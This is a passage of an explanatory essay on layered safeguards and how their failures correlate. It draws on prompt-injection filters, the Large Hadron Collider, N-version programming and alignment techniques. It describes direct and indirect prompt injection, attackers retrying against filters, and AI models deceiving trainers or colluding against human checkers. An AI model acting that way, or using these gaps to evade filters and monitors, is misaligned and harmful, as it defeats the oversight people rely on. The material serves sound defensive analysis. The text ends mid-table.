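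No number of filters on pathway A can bring the total below 4. Security that stopped only 13.5% of thefts would reduce the total as much as the output filter does. But each further security measure on pathway B removes less risk. A second independent measure that stopped half of the remaining thefts would remove one more unit, and a third would remove only 0.5. The output filter removes 0.54, so if the costs are the same, it is a better choice than the third measure.

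These comparisons depend on how much risk each pathway carries, which nobody knows precisely, but a rough estimate is often enough. In this example, better security reduces total risk more than the output filter does unless pathway A carries more than about 85% of the original risk. The sum also treats the risk on each pathway as fixed, although an attacker who meets a filter on one pathway may switch to another.

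### Layers that cannot see the attack

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives a similar calculation for an AI assistant that looks up an insurance company's documents. The assistant faces several kinds of attack. In a direct injection, the user types instructions meant to override the assistant's rules. In an indirect injection, an attacker hides such instructions in a document the assistant later reads. In unauthorised retrieval, a user gets the assistant to fetch a file the user has no right to see.

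The table shows the share of each attack that gets through as the company adds safeguards. The percentages follow from detection rates that Darapaneni and colleagues chose for illustration, so they are not measurements of a real product.

| Safeguards in place | Direct injection | Indirect injection | Unauthorised retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| Plus an input filter | 12% | 76% | 100% |
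| Plus an output filter | 6% | 42% | 100% |
| Plus access control on documents | 6% | 42% | 2% |
| Plus a quarantined model | 6% | 4.2% | 2% |

The input filter stops 70% of the direct injections that reach it but only 5% of the indirect ones, because it checks what the user types and not what the assistant retrieves. The quarantined model stops most of the rest. It reads untrusted documents and passes on a structured summary, and it has no permissions for an attacker to exploit. None of the first three safeguards reduces unauthorised retrieval, which looks like an ordinary request. Checking whether the user has permission to open the document stops nearly all of it.

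A company that tested its first three safeguards only against direct injections would conclude that 6% of attacks get through. If the three kinds of attack were equally common, the true figure would be 49%. Adding access control would reduce it to 17%, while even a perfect extra filter for direct injections would reduce it only to 47%.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI agents, also treats protections at different stages of an agent's work as complements, so a designer can't choose one in place of another. Controls on an agent's actions can't fully neutralise poisoned information that it took in earlier, and careful screening of incoming information doesn't remove the need for those controls.

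Each filter also blocks some harmless requests. Darapaneni and colleagues calculate that the assistant, with input and output filters in place, wrongly blocks 4.9% of legitimate requests. Two independent filters would produce about that rate if each wrongly blocked 2.5% of legitimate requests, and ten such filters would wrongly block 22%. Extra layers on a well-protected pathway can therefore annoy many users while stopping very few additional attacks.

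### What gets past both filters

Multiplying the failure rates of two filters assumes that an attack which has beaten the input filter is no more likely than any other to beat the output filter. A more general rule does without that assumption:

P(both fail) = P(input filter fails) × P(output filter fails, given that the input filter failed)

Suppose a developer tests an input filter and an output filter separately, with 1,000 attacks on each, and each filter misses 100. If the failures are independent, the output filter will miss about 10 of the 100 attacks that passed the input filter, so about 1% of all attacks will get through. If the same difficult attacks tend to fool both filters, the output filter might miss 50 of those 100, and 5% will get through. The developer can't tell from the two failure rates which case applies, because each filter misses 10% of attacks in both cases.

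Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write the same relationship in terms of correlation. If the filters fail with probabilities q₁ and q₂, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, then:

P(both fail) = q₁q₂ + ρ × √[q₁(1 − q₁) × q₂(1 − q₂)]

For two filters that each miss 10% of attacks, this gives:

| Correlation between failures (ρ) | Attacks that pass both filters |
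|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

A correlation of only 0.1 nearly doubles the number of attacks that get through. The output filter is still useful as long as it catches something that the input filter misses. At a correlation of 0.5, it reduces successful attacks from 10% to 5.5%, which may well be enough to justify using it. But a developer that had counted on 1% would face more than five times as many successful attacks as it expected.

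The failures of two safeguards can also be negatively correlated. If the developer trained the output filter on the attacks that the input filter misses, each filter could miss 10% of attacks without any attack getting past both.

A less reliable filter can therefore be the better addition. The output filter in the example misses 10% of all attacks but half of those that passed the input filter. Replacing it with one that misses 30% of attacks, whether or not they passed the input filter, would lower the share that gets through both filters from 5% to 3%. Dung and Mai (2025) similarly argue in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that researchers trying to make AI systems behave as intended should often prefer techniques that fail in different circumstances from existing ones, even if the new techniques fail more often.

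Dung and Mai give an extreme example to show how much correlation between failures matters. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail only once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if their failures were perfectly correlated. In the second case, a single technique with a 1% failure rate would be ten times as safe as all ten combined.

To find out how much protection an output filter adds to an input filter, a developer should test it on attacks that have already passed the input filter. This takes many more trials than testing the output filter alone. By the rule of three, the output filter has to block 300 such attacks without a failure to show that it misses fewer than 1% of them. If the input filter lets through one attack in ten, the developer has to start with about 3,000 attacks.

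The formula with ρ also assumes that both safeguards see the same input. That isn't true if, for example, one safeguard rewrites the user's message before passing it on. The developer then has to test attacks on the whole system as deployed. When Alotaibi and Ahmed did this, more attacks succeeded than they had estimated from the separate layers. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) likewise measures how the errors of different safeguards are related instead of assuming they are independent.

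### Common causes

Two safeguards can fail together because a single problem defeats both, which engineers call a common-cause failure. For instance, a message in Telugu written in Latin letters may get past an input filter that can't read it, and an output filter with the same weakness will miss the reply.

If c is the probability that a common cause defeats both safeguards, and q₁ and q₂ are their failure probabilities when it does not, then:

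P(both fail) = c + (1 − c) × q₁q₂

With q₁ and q₂ at 10% and c at 2%, both safeguards fail in 2.98% of cases, about three times the 1% obtained by multiplying q₁ and q₂. The common cause accounts for two thirds of those failures. Sakharov uses this formula for the collider's barriers, but calls it illustrative and not a general formula for reliability.

In this formula, as with the coverage limit for tests, the chance that all the safeguards fail cannot fall below c, however good each one becomes. The table compares ways of improving the two filters in the example.

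| Change | Chance that all the filters fail |
|---|---|
| No change | 2.98% |
| Halve each filter's own failure rate | 2.25% |
| Add a third filter (10% failure) with the same weakness | 2.10% |
| Halve the chance of the common cause | 1.99% |
| Add a safeguard that fails half the time but independently | 1.49% |

The independent safeguard is by far the least reliable in the table, but adding it helps most because it still works half the time when the common cause makes all the others fail. For instance, a developer worried about messages in unfamiliar languages might limit what new accounts can do until it has checked who owns them. That check would miss many attackers, but it would not rely on understanding their messages.

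A developer can easily make the mistake of putting each filter's overall miss rate into the formula. If each filter misses 10% of attacks in testing, that 10% already includes the attacks that defeat both. With c at 2%, each filter's own failure rate is about 8.2%, and both fail in about 2.7% of cases. The error is small here, but the developer still has to estimate c, which it can't do by testing each filter separately.

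One way to estimate c is to assume it is a fixed fraction of the safeguards' failure probability. Reliability engineers call this fraction a beta factor, and it appears in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. *CivicShield* (2026), a proposed set of defences for government chatbots, uses a beta factor of at most 0.15. For two layers that each fail 10% of the time, common causes would then add at most 1.5 percentage points to their joint failure rate. But the paper bases this limit on the share of attack types in its own list that don't depend on the features the layers examine. Like counting topics to judge coverage, this ignores how much each attack type matters.

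*CivicShield* also has its own formula for correlated layers, which gives a different answer from Alotaibi and Ahmed's. If two layers each fail 10% of the time and have a correlation of 0.5, their joint failure rate is 3.2% under *CivicShield*'s formula and 5.5% under Alotaibi and Ahmed's. To interpret a reported correlation between safeguards, readers need to know which formula it belongs to.

### Barriers at the Large Hadron Collider

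The Large Hadron Collider has carefully engineered layers of protection because each of its two proton beams is designed to store 362 megajoules of energy, enough to do extensive damage if the beam escapes. Several instruments can detect a developing fault. If a magnet's power supply fails, electrical sensors may pick it up before the beam has moved much. Other instruments can detect the beam leaving its normal path or losing particles.

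These instruments measure different things, so one kind of error is unlikely to affect them all. But Sakharov points out that they may all rely on the same equipment to remove the beam from the ring. If that equipment fails, having three warnings is no better than having one. He therefore distinguishes redundancy, which means having more than one way to perform a function, from independence, which means that one failure doesn't make another much more likely. Using different technologies can help make barriers independent but doesn't guarantee it.

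The same distinction applies to a developer with three separate monitors that all send their alerts to one overworked employee. Testing each monitor would not reveal this shared weakness. Sakharov makes a similar point about the collider, where a successful sensor test doesn't establish that the rest of the chain will work.

A safeguard must also act in time. A proton beam circles the collider's ring in about 89 microseconds, and some failures become dangerous within one or a few turns. When a fault develops too quickly for any system to detect it and remove the beam, the collider relies on solid absorbers and collimators that are already in place. Similarly, a monitor that reviews an AI service's conversations overnight can't stop a dangerous answer given that afternoon. Its failure probability for that answer is 100%, although it may still prevent the user from getting another.

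Safeguards can stop working without anyone noticing. Suppose a filter misses 10% of attacks when it is running, but unnoticed faults switch it off 5% of the time. Its overall failure probability is then 14.5%. At the collider, the beam is permitted to run only while every required protection system is sending its signal. A developer could copy this by making its model stop answering whenever a filter stops working, though this would interrupt users more often.

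Even good engineers can misjudge how severe an accident could be. In September 2008, an electrical fault at CERN's Large Hadron Collider released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. The helium escaped substantially faster than in the worst credible accident in an earlier risk analysis, and CERN changed its protection measures afterwards. A barrier's estimated failure probability applies to the accidents its designers considered, and the barrier may be much more likely to fail in a larger one.

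### Prevention, response and resilience

The filters in the earlier examples are all meant to stop harm before it starts, but other safeguards take effect later. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides defences by when they act. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to begin. Response keeps it from becoming global. Resilience helps some people survive a global catastrophe and eventually recover.

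Against an engineered virus, for example, prevention could include keeping dangerous information away from terrorists, response could include detecting and containing the outbreak early, and resilience could include self-sufficient shelters. For the virus to cause extinction, it has to get past all three:

P(extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(it becomes global, given a catastrophe) × P(extinction, given a global catastrophe)

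This product is exact even if the defences are not independent, because each probability is conditional on the failure of the defences before it. But those probabilities are hard to estimate. For example, terrorists who release a virus despite every precaution may be unusually capable, so the chance of containing their virus could be lower than the record of ordinary outbreaks suggests.

Suppose the three probabilities are 10%, 20% and 5%, so the chance of extinction is their product, 0.1%. Halving any one of them would halve the chance of extinction. Subtracting five percentage points would halve it if taken from the 10%, cut it by a quarter if taken from the 20%, and eliminate it if taken from the 5%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise comparing defences by how many times a given effort could halve each probability.

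Their example is a large asteroid. If one struck Earth and caused a catastrophe, the damage would almost certainly be global, so the middle probability is close to 100% and very hard to reduce. Governments would do more good by spending money on finding and deflecting asteroids, or on securing food for survivors.

When all three defences have a decent chance of working, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend spending a significant amount on each. They argue that each defence has diminishing returns, so once the cheapest improvements to one run out, improving another becomes just as cost-effective. Spreading the money therefore makes sense only with a large budget, and with a small one it can be better to put everything into the defence with the cheapest improvements.

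The halving rule also applies only to extinction. In the example, halving the probability of a catastrophe would also halve the chance of smaller disasters. Halving the chance of extinction after a global catastrophe would leave the chance of a catastrophe at 10% and of a global catastrophe at 2%. Anyone who also cares about those disasters has a reason to spend more on prevention.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves out interactions between defences. For example, travel restrictions might slow the spread of a pandemic but also delay research on a treatment. A single event can also weaken several defences at once. In 1977, a terrorist attack at another airport forced many planes to divert to Tenerife, where the congestion meant that planes could no longer use separate routes for taxiing and take-off. Two airliners then collided on the runway in the deadliest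 accident in aviation history. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think that reducing underlying risk factors, such as terrorism, regional wars and poor international cooperation, may be more effective than strengthening a defence against one risk, though they leave the question open.

### A person and an AI checking the same work

Combining safeguards can also make an unreliable AI system useful. The LabSafety Bench paper concluded that current models were unsafe to use in laboratories because none identified more than 70% of hazards. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) criticises this benchmark and argues that safety depends on how many hazards the model and a human researcher both miss.

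If a researcher notices 80% of hazards and an AI checker notices 60%, they miss 20% and 40% respectively. Multiplying those figures gives 8% that both miss, compared with 20% for the researcher alone. Radpour's table also covers a better AI and a tired researcher on a night shift:

| Hazards the researcher finds | Hazards the AI finds | Hazards both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 8% |
| 80% | 70% | 6% |
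| 50% | 70% | 15% |

Radpour labels these figures as projections. They are not laboratory results, and they assume that the AI is no worse at finding the hazards that the researcher misses than at finding other hazards. If the researcher is 80% accurate and the AI 60%, the share of hazards that both miss could be anything from zero to 20%. At 20%, the AI would miss everything that the researcher missed and so add nothing.

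Radpour expects little overlap because people miss hazards through tiredness, distraction and habit, none of which affects a language model. This is plausible for a hazard that a rested researcher would have seen, but less convincing for an obscure one, such as a reaction that few textbooks mention, because the researcher and the model may both be unaware of it.

The researcher also has to act on the warnings. If they follow up only half of the AI's correct ones, 14% of hazards get through. The researcher may also become less careful because the AI is checking. If their own detection rate fell from 80% to 50%, the pair would miss 20% of hazards, as many as the researcher used to miss alone. If they also followed up only half of the correct warnings, a fall to about 71% would cancel the benefit. Radpour accepts that the gain depends on how people respond to the AI, and describes uncritical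 deference to its mistakes as the most dangerous case.

False alarms make it harder to keep people's attention. Radpour treats them mainly as a nuisance, much less serious than a missed hazard. But suppose a laboratory checks 1,000 procedures, ten of which are hazardous, and the AI flags six of those ten along with 10% of the safe ones. The staff would receive 105 warnings, 99 of them false. After a few weeks, many people would probably stop reading the warnings carefully. Sakharov describes a similar problem at the collider, where frequent unnecessary shutdowns may obscure real faults.

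If the AI replaced the researcher completely, the laboratory would miss 40% of hazards instead of 20%. The benchmark result is therefore a good reason not to let the AI run experiments alone, but a poor reason to stop it from commenting on a researcher's plans, since the AI can still be useful as a second checker. A laboratory could test whether those comments help by planting known hazards in practice exercises and counting how many staff miss with and without the AI. That count would reflect overlapping mistakes, ignored warnings and misplaced trust, which the product of two accuracy scores leaves out.

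## Do different safeguards fail at the same time?

Different safeguards often fail at the same time, even when their builders never spoke to each other. The clearest evidence comes from software engineering, where researchers have counted how often separately written programs fail on the same input. Studies of language models have found a similar overlap, but most of them examine wrong exam answers and forecasts rather than failures to stop attacks.

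### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. The computer runs all the versions and uses the output that the majority produce. If the versions fail independently, two of them will rarely be wrong at once, so the group should be far more reliable than any single version.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether an object was a threat. The students were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Nine programs from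 Virginia and 18 from California passed, and Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random cases. They checked the answers against a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

Each program was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, there would have been fewer than 130 such cases. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, but the evidence was much stronger than that, since the count was about 100 standard deviations above what independence predicts.

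About half of the faults they found involved two or more programs. In their first analysis, every fault shared by several programs appeared in programs from both universities. One part of the task required the program to check whether three points lay on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot about 180 degrees. As a result, one of these programs failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

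Programs that contain the same mistake don't always fail on the same cases. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers when the computer works with limited precision. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one program fail on only eight cases.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, an early advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected to the experiment. Knight and Leveson quote their objections at length and respond to them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990). The critics said that the programming was casual, the programmers were classroom students, 200 acceptance tests were far too few, and the program was too small to leave much room for different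 solutions. In the critics' own study of six programs, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

Knight and Leveson replied that their programs were at least as reliable as those in the UCLA studies with published failure rates, and that the 200 tests were in addition to the students' own testing. They argued that counting identical faults doesn't show how often programs fail together, because different mistakes can make programs fail on the same input. They also pointed out that the UCLA specification was 64 pages long and dictated many of the algorithms, which left its programmers less room to differ.

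Knight and Leveson have a much stronger case on the statistical question. They could find no test of independence in the UCLA study. A NASA team that included one of their critics tested for independence in 20 programs and also rejected it. But student programs of a few hundred lines can't show how often large professional systems would fail together, and Knight and Leveson said in 1986 that their result might not extend to other programs.

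The experiment also found a large benefit from voting. According to the reply, an average program failed on about 700 cases in a million. An average group of three, which fails when at least two of its programs do, failed on about 40. If the failures had been independent, the group would have failed on about one. An engineer who assumed independence would have been right to use three programs, but would have underestimated the group's failure rate by a factor of about 40.

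### Hard cases

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained how separately built programs can fail together even when their programmers have no contact. Some inputs are harder than others, and most programmers will struggle with the same ones.

Their argument also works for safeguards. Let θ be the probability that a layer fails on a particular case, so that θ is high for hard cases and low for easy ones. Suppose two layers have the same θ on each case and, for any given case, fail independently. The chance that both fail on that case is θ × θ. Over all cases, the chance that both fail is the average of θ², and by the definition of variance:

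P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the product of the two failure rates. The second term can't be negative, and it is zero only if every case is equally hard.

For example, suppose that 90% of attacks are easy to stop and each layer misses 1% of them. The other 10% are hard, and each layer misses 91% of those. Each layer then misses 10% of attacks overall:

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.91 = 0.10

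But the share of attacks that both layers miss is:

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.91² = 0.083

Both layers fail on 8.3% of attacks, rather than the 1% expected if their failures were independent. An attack that the first layer misses has a 91% chance of being a hard one, so the second layer will probably miss it too.

Adding more layers of this kind helps slowly. Three would miss 7.5% of attacks, ten would miss 3.9%, and 25 would be needed to reach the 1% that two independent layers would achieve. Improving the layers' average performance may not help much either. If two layers stopped missing easy attacks, both would still fail on 8.3% of attacks. If each instead halved its failure rate on hard attacks, both would fail on only 2.1%.

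Here the safeguards' failures overlap only because some cases are harder than others for both safeguards, whereas in the common-cause formula given earlier, a single event defeats both. A developer could therefore inspect both safeguards, find no shared component and still be wrong to multiply their failure rates.

Eckhardt and Lee give a numerical example for versions that vote, with an average failure rate of 2 in 10,000. If failures were independent, five versions would be enough to bring the group's failure rate below one in a billion. With the spread of difficulty they assume, it takes 17 versions.

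Voting can also make errors more likely. If 60% of programmers would get a case wrong, a larger group is more likely to have a wrong majority than a smaller one. A developer that has several models vote on whether a message is dangerous faces the same problem with any message that most of them misclassify. It could instead block a message whenever any model flags it, but this would cause more false alarms.

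### Layers with different weaknesses

Two layers don't have to find the same cases hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams write by deliberately different methods. Each method then has its own θ:

P(both fail) = average of θ for A × average of θ for B + covariance of the two

The covariance is positive if the cases that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. If those cases tend to be easy for B, the covariance is negative, and the two layers fail together less often than independent layers would.

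In the example above, each layer misses 91% of the hardest tenth of attacks and 1% of the rest. The table uses the same figures and varies only how much the two layers' hard attacks overlap.

| Share of one layer's hard attacks that are also hard for the other | Attacks that both layers miss |
|---|---|
| All | 8.3% |
| Half | 4.2% |
| One in ten | 1.0% |
| None | 0.19% |

Chance alone would produce an overlap of one in ten, so that row matches independence. With no overlap, the layers do better than independent layers would. Littlewood reached the same conclusion for hardware in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*.

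It is unclear how often real systems do better than independence. In *Modelling software design diversity* (2001), Littlewood, Popov and Strigini reported one experiment with a negative correlation between failures, but they called it rather contrived and saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. It is safer to expect that different methods will reduce the overlap in failures without removing it.

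Littlewood and colleagues also warn against choosing a method only because it is different. If it produces much less reliable programs, a pair with one program from each method can be less reliable than two programs built by the better method. The advantage of using different methods also holds for systems that fail only when every version fails. With majority voting among three versions, a mixture of methods can do worse than a single method.

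Independence between safeguards is hardest to test when the required failure rate is extremely low, which is also when developers most want to rely on it. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence in such cases. By the rule of three, testing would take an impractically large number of trials without a failure.

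### Seven techniques and seven weaknesses

No one has run the equivalent of the 27-program experiment on alignment techniques, the main methods of making AI systems behave as intended. Dung and Mai instead reasoned about whether each of seven techniques would have a real chance of failing under any of seven conditions.

Seven general conditions could each cause many safety techniques to fail. A technique may be so expensive, or weaken a model so much, that developers won't use it. AI may become extremely capable or improve in a sudden jump. A model may learn early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' aims (deception). AI systems meant to check one another may cooperate against people (collusion). Training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, can make a model behave badly in general (emergent misalignment). Checking an answer may be nearly as hard as producing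 it. Finally, good behaviour learned in training may not carry over to new situations.

The table puts Dung and Mai's ticks and crosses into words.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions under which it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the ones they prefer | Capability, deception, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalisation |
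| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | Another AI rates the answers using written principles | Capability, deception, collusion, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalisation |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, which may outperform its supervisor | Capability, deception, collusion, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalisation |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides, and a person picks the winner | Capability, collusion, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalisation; cost unclear |
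| Representation engineering | Developers find and adjust the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty | Deception, generalisation |
| Scientist AI | A proposed system explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals | Cost; capability and collusion unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, and training passes on the combined skill | Cost, generalisation |

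Training on human feedback, training on AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are all cheap to add to current models, and they share five weaknesses. They differ only on collusion between AIs, which doesn't threaten human feedback because that method doesn't rely on a second AI. A developer that used all three could count three layers of defence, but a model that had learned early to deceive its trainers might get past all of them.

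Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. A model that is already deceptive might fool the people adjusting its internal patterns, but in a debate its opponent has an incentive to expose it. Representation engineering doesn't depend on a human judge being able to follow the argument or on two AIs not colluding. Dung and Mai conclude that using both prevents almost all the failure modes, and they recommend more research on combining them.

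That conclusion needs some care because Dung and Mai report their results inconsistently. Their closing discussion treats deception as representation engineering's only weakness, but their table and detailed analysis also include generalisation. Debate has that weakness too, so the two techniques would still have one in common. Dung and Mai also don't know of any highly capable model trained with debate, so it is unclear whether the two techniques would work together.

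Iterated amplification has a larger discrepancy. In the table, it is not marked as prone to deception or collusion, but Dung and Mai write in the text that it may be prone to both. Counting these gives it four weaknesses instead of two, so it would no longer be among the techniques with the fewest, as Scientist AI is. They also describe capability as a failure mode of Scientist AI, but the table has a question mark there.

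All of these entries are Dung and Mai's judgements rather than measurements, and they call their analysis highly exploratory. The table can't show whether two techniques that share a weakness, such as vulnerability to deception, would fail together nearly always or only occasionally. Dung and Mai also deliberately left out failure conditions specific to a few techniques, such as people being no easier to persuade of truths than of falsehoods in a debate, so the table makes the techniques look more alike than a full list would. It is most useful as a guide to which combinations researchers should test first.

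### Mistakes that language models share

Language models have made it easy to write many versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with the idea again. Developers also use one model to filter, grade or monitor another. The benefit of both practices depends on how often the models make the same mistakes.

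In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models using two public collections of multiple-choice results. They counted how often both models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
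| Stanford's Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

More accurate models made more similar mistakes. On Helm, the expected agreement rises from about 60% for two models of average accuracy to about 74% for two models one standard deviation above average. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Goel and colleagues, also from 2025, that found the same trend with a different measure. If the trend has continued, today's models share more of their remaining mistakes than the models in these studies did.

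Part of the overlap may come from the questions, though. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others. If the official answer is itself wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and be marked wrong, and such questions will make up a larger share of an accurate model's errors. Kim and colleagues' measure also starts from questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often they fail together, which is what matters for two filters in a row.

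Forecasting studies come closer to measuring whether failures coincide. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. These figures are hard to interpret, because two forecasters who answered "50%" every time would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular misconception. The models may also have seen some of the outcomes in their training data.

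Adding more copies of the same model helps very little. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), errors made by copies of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. At 0.68, ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, by the same calculation used to reduce 300 related biology questions to 88. A market of ten honest copies was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy, a difference well within the margin of error.

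Models can share errors even on obscure subjects. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested four language models on the features of 300 writing systems. Their accuracy varied, but their patterns of false positives correlated at about 0.91 on average, after adjusting for how common each feature was.

Whether such figures are surprising depends on what they are compared with. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that conclusions about whether models agree "too much" can change drastically with the definition of independence and with the models and questions chosen. In the example with easy and hard attacks, the two layers fail independently on any given attack, so a comparison that allows for difficulty would find no excess agreement. A comparison using only average failure rates would find that the layers fail together eight times as often as expected. A developer calculating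 its residual risk needs the second comparison, because an attack that gets through does the same harm whatever the reason. To decide what to fix, it also needs the first, to find out whether the attacks are hard for everyone to stop or its layers share a defect.

### Where shared failures come from

Shared training data may explain why different models make the same mistakes. All the main language models learn from large parts of the public internet, so their data has many of the same gaps and popular errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests this as one explanation for its results, along with similar feedback training and architecture, but doesn't test which mattered most. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) trained different kinds of model on the same tabular data and found that every pair had positively correlated errors. Shared data could explain this, but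 cases that are hard for every model would produce the same pattern.

Models can also share an ancestor. On Helm, two Llama models from Meta, one of which appears to be based on the other, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. For a model from Google and one from a company called Writer, the figure was 99.87%, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. A developer that bought a filter from each of these two companies might believe it had two layers of defence when it had little more than one. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers or model families can overstate how diverse a system is, and recommends measuring how the models behave.

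A shared evaluator can give several safeguards the same blind spot. When Kim and colleagues used one model to judge others, the judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The effect was larger for models from the same company as the judge. If a developer uses the same judge to train its model, tune its filters and test the result, an answer that the judge wrongly accepts could pass all three. Companies can also share an evaluator's mistakes, as the testing fault that affected four AI developers in 2026 shows.

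People share assumptions too. When Knight and Leveson asked their programmers which parts of the task had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. Knight and Leveson also mention an aircraft that crashed because one kind of vibration affected all three parts of a triple-redundant system. The system was protected against the failure of any one part, but its designers had apparently not planned for a single cause that would affect all three.

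### How much diversity helps

Using models from different companies reduces the overlap somewhat. In Kim and colleagues' analysis of the Hugging Face data, two average models with the same company and architecture would choose the same wrong answer about 54% of the time, compared with about 40% if both company and architecture differ. Chance alone would give 13%, so the change removes about a third of the agreement above chance. On Helm, choosing a different company lowers agreement by only about two percentage points.

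Software engineers have found larger benefits. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment with professional programmers in which a second version of a program took over when a check detected an error in the first. This masked about 70% of the first version's failures, well below what would be expected if the two versions failed independently.

Running two copies of the same program can prevent some failures if the copies receive slightly different inputs. Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem, a maker of fault-tolerant computers, whose systems ran two copies of the same software without keeping them exactly in step. This setup tolerated 82% of software failures, because many faults appear only when the computer is in a particular state. An AI developer could try something similar by having a filter check both a message and a paraphrase of it. That would help with failures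 that depend on exact wording, but not with subjects that the filter handles poorly in any wording.

These results don't show whether diversity is the best use of a developer's money. Littlewood and colleagues found too little public data to say whether two different versions are better than one version given the same total effort. Once the first version is good, a second is probably better value than more testing, because each further round of testing finds fewer and smaller faults. More testing is probably better value if the first version still has faults that ordinary testing would catch.

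Aircraft makers have disagreed about this too. Airbus used diverse software in the flight controls of its A320. Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777, although it did use different types of processor. Keeping the software teams separate would have restricted their communication with the system engineers, which Boeing regarded as an important defence against errors in the requirements. An AI developer that separates its filter teams to make their work more diverse takes the same risk, because a team that discovers a new kind of attack may be unable to warn the others.

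## Do layers hold against an opponent who looks for the gaps?

Layered safeguards can stop most low-skilled attackers, but not yet a determined expert. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the institute's testers have found a way past the safeguards of every system they have tested.

The shared failures described so far were accidental. A programmer forgot that an angle could be 180 degrees, and the same case also defeated other programs. An attacker deliberately looks for cases that defeat several programs at once.

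### Trying again

An attacker who fails can try again. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an attack with a 1% chance of working on each try has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent tries. Real models show a similar effect. As mentioned earlier, prompt injection succeeds roughly 50% of the time when the attacker gets ten tries, though Bengio and colleagues report that this rate had been falling slightly.

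An attacker can also learn from refusals, so later attempts are often better than earlier ones. A filter's failure rate on a fixed list of attacks is therefore weak evidence of how long it will hold against someone who keeps adjusting their attacks.

Retrying works less well if the developer notices failed attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each failure has a 10% chance of leading the developer to close the attacker's account. An attacker with one account would succeed only about 9% of the time, even if they kept trying until it was closed. With ten accounts, the chance would rise to about 62%. Closing accounts therefore protects much better if new ones are hard to open.

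### When a blocked attacker goes elsewhere

In the earlier two-pathway example, an input filter removed 5.4 of the 6 units of risk from amateurs on pathway A but left the 4 units from theft of the model's weights on pathway B unchanged. The total fell from 10 to 4.6, or by 54%, on the assumption that blocked attackers give up. If half of the blocked harm moves to pathway B instead, which has no protection, it adds back 2.7 units and the total becomes 7.3, a fall of only 27% from the original 10.

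In general, if the second pathway is unprotected and equally harmful:

fall in total risk = risk the safeguard stops × (1 − share that moves elsewhere)

The table shows how this changes the value of the developer's next safeguard. The options are still a second 90% filter on A or security that stops half of the harm on B.

| Share of blocked harm that moves to B | Total risk with the first filter | Further fall from a second filter on A | Further fall from better security on B |
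|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.60 | 0.54 | 2.00 |
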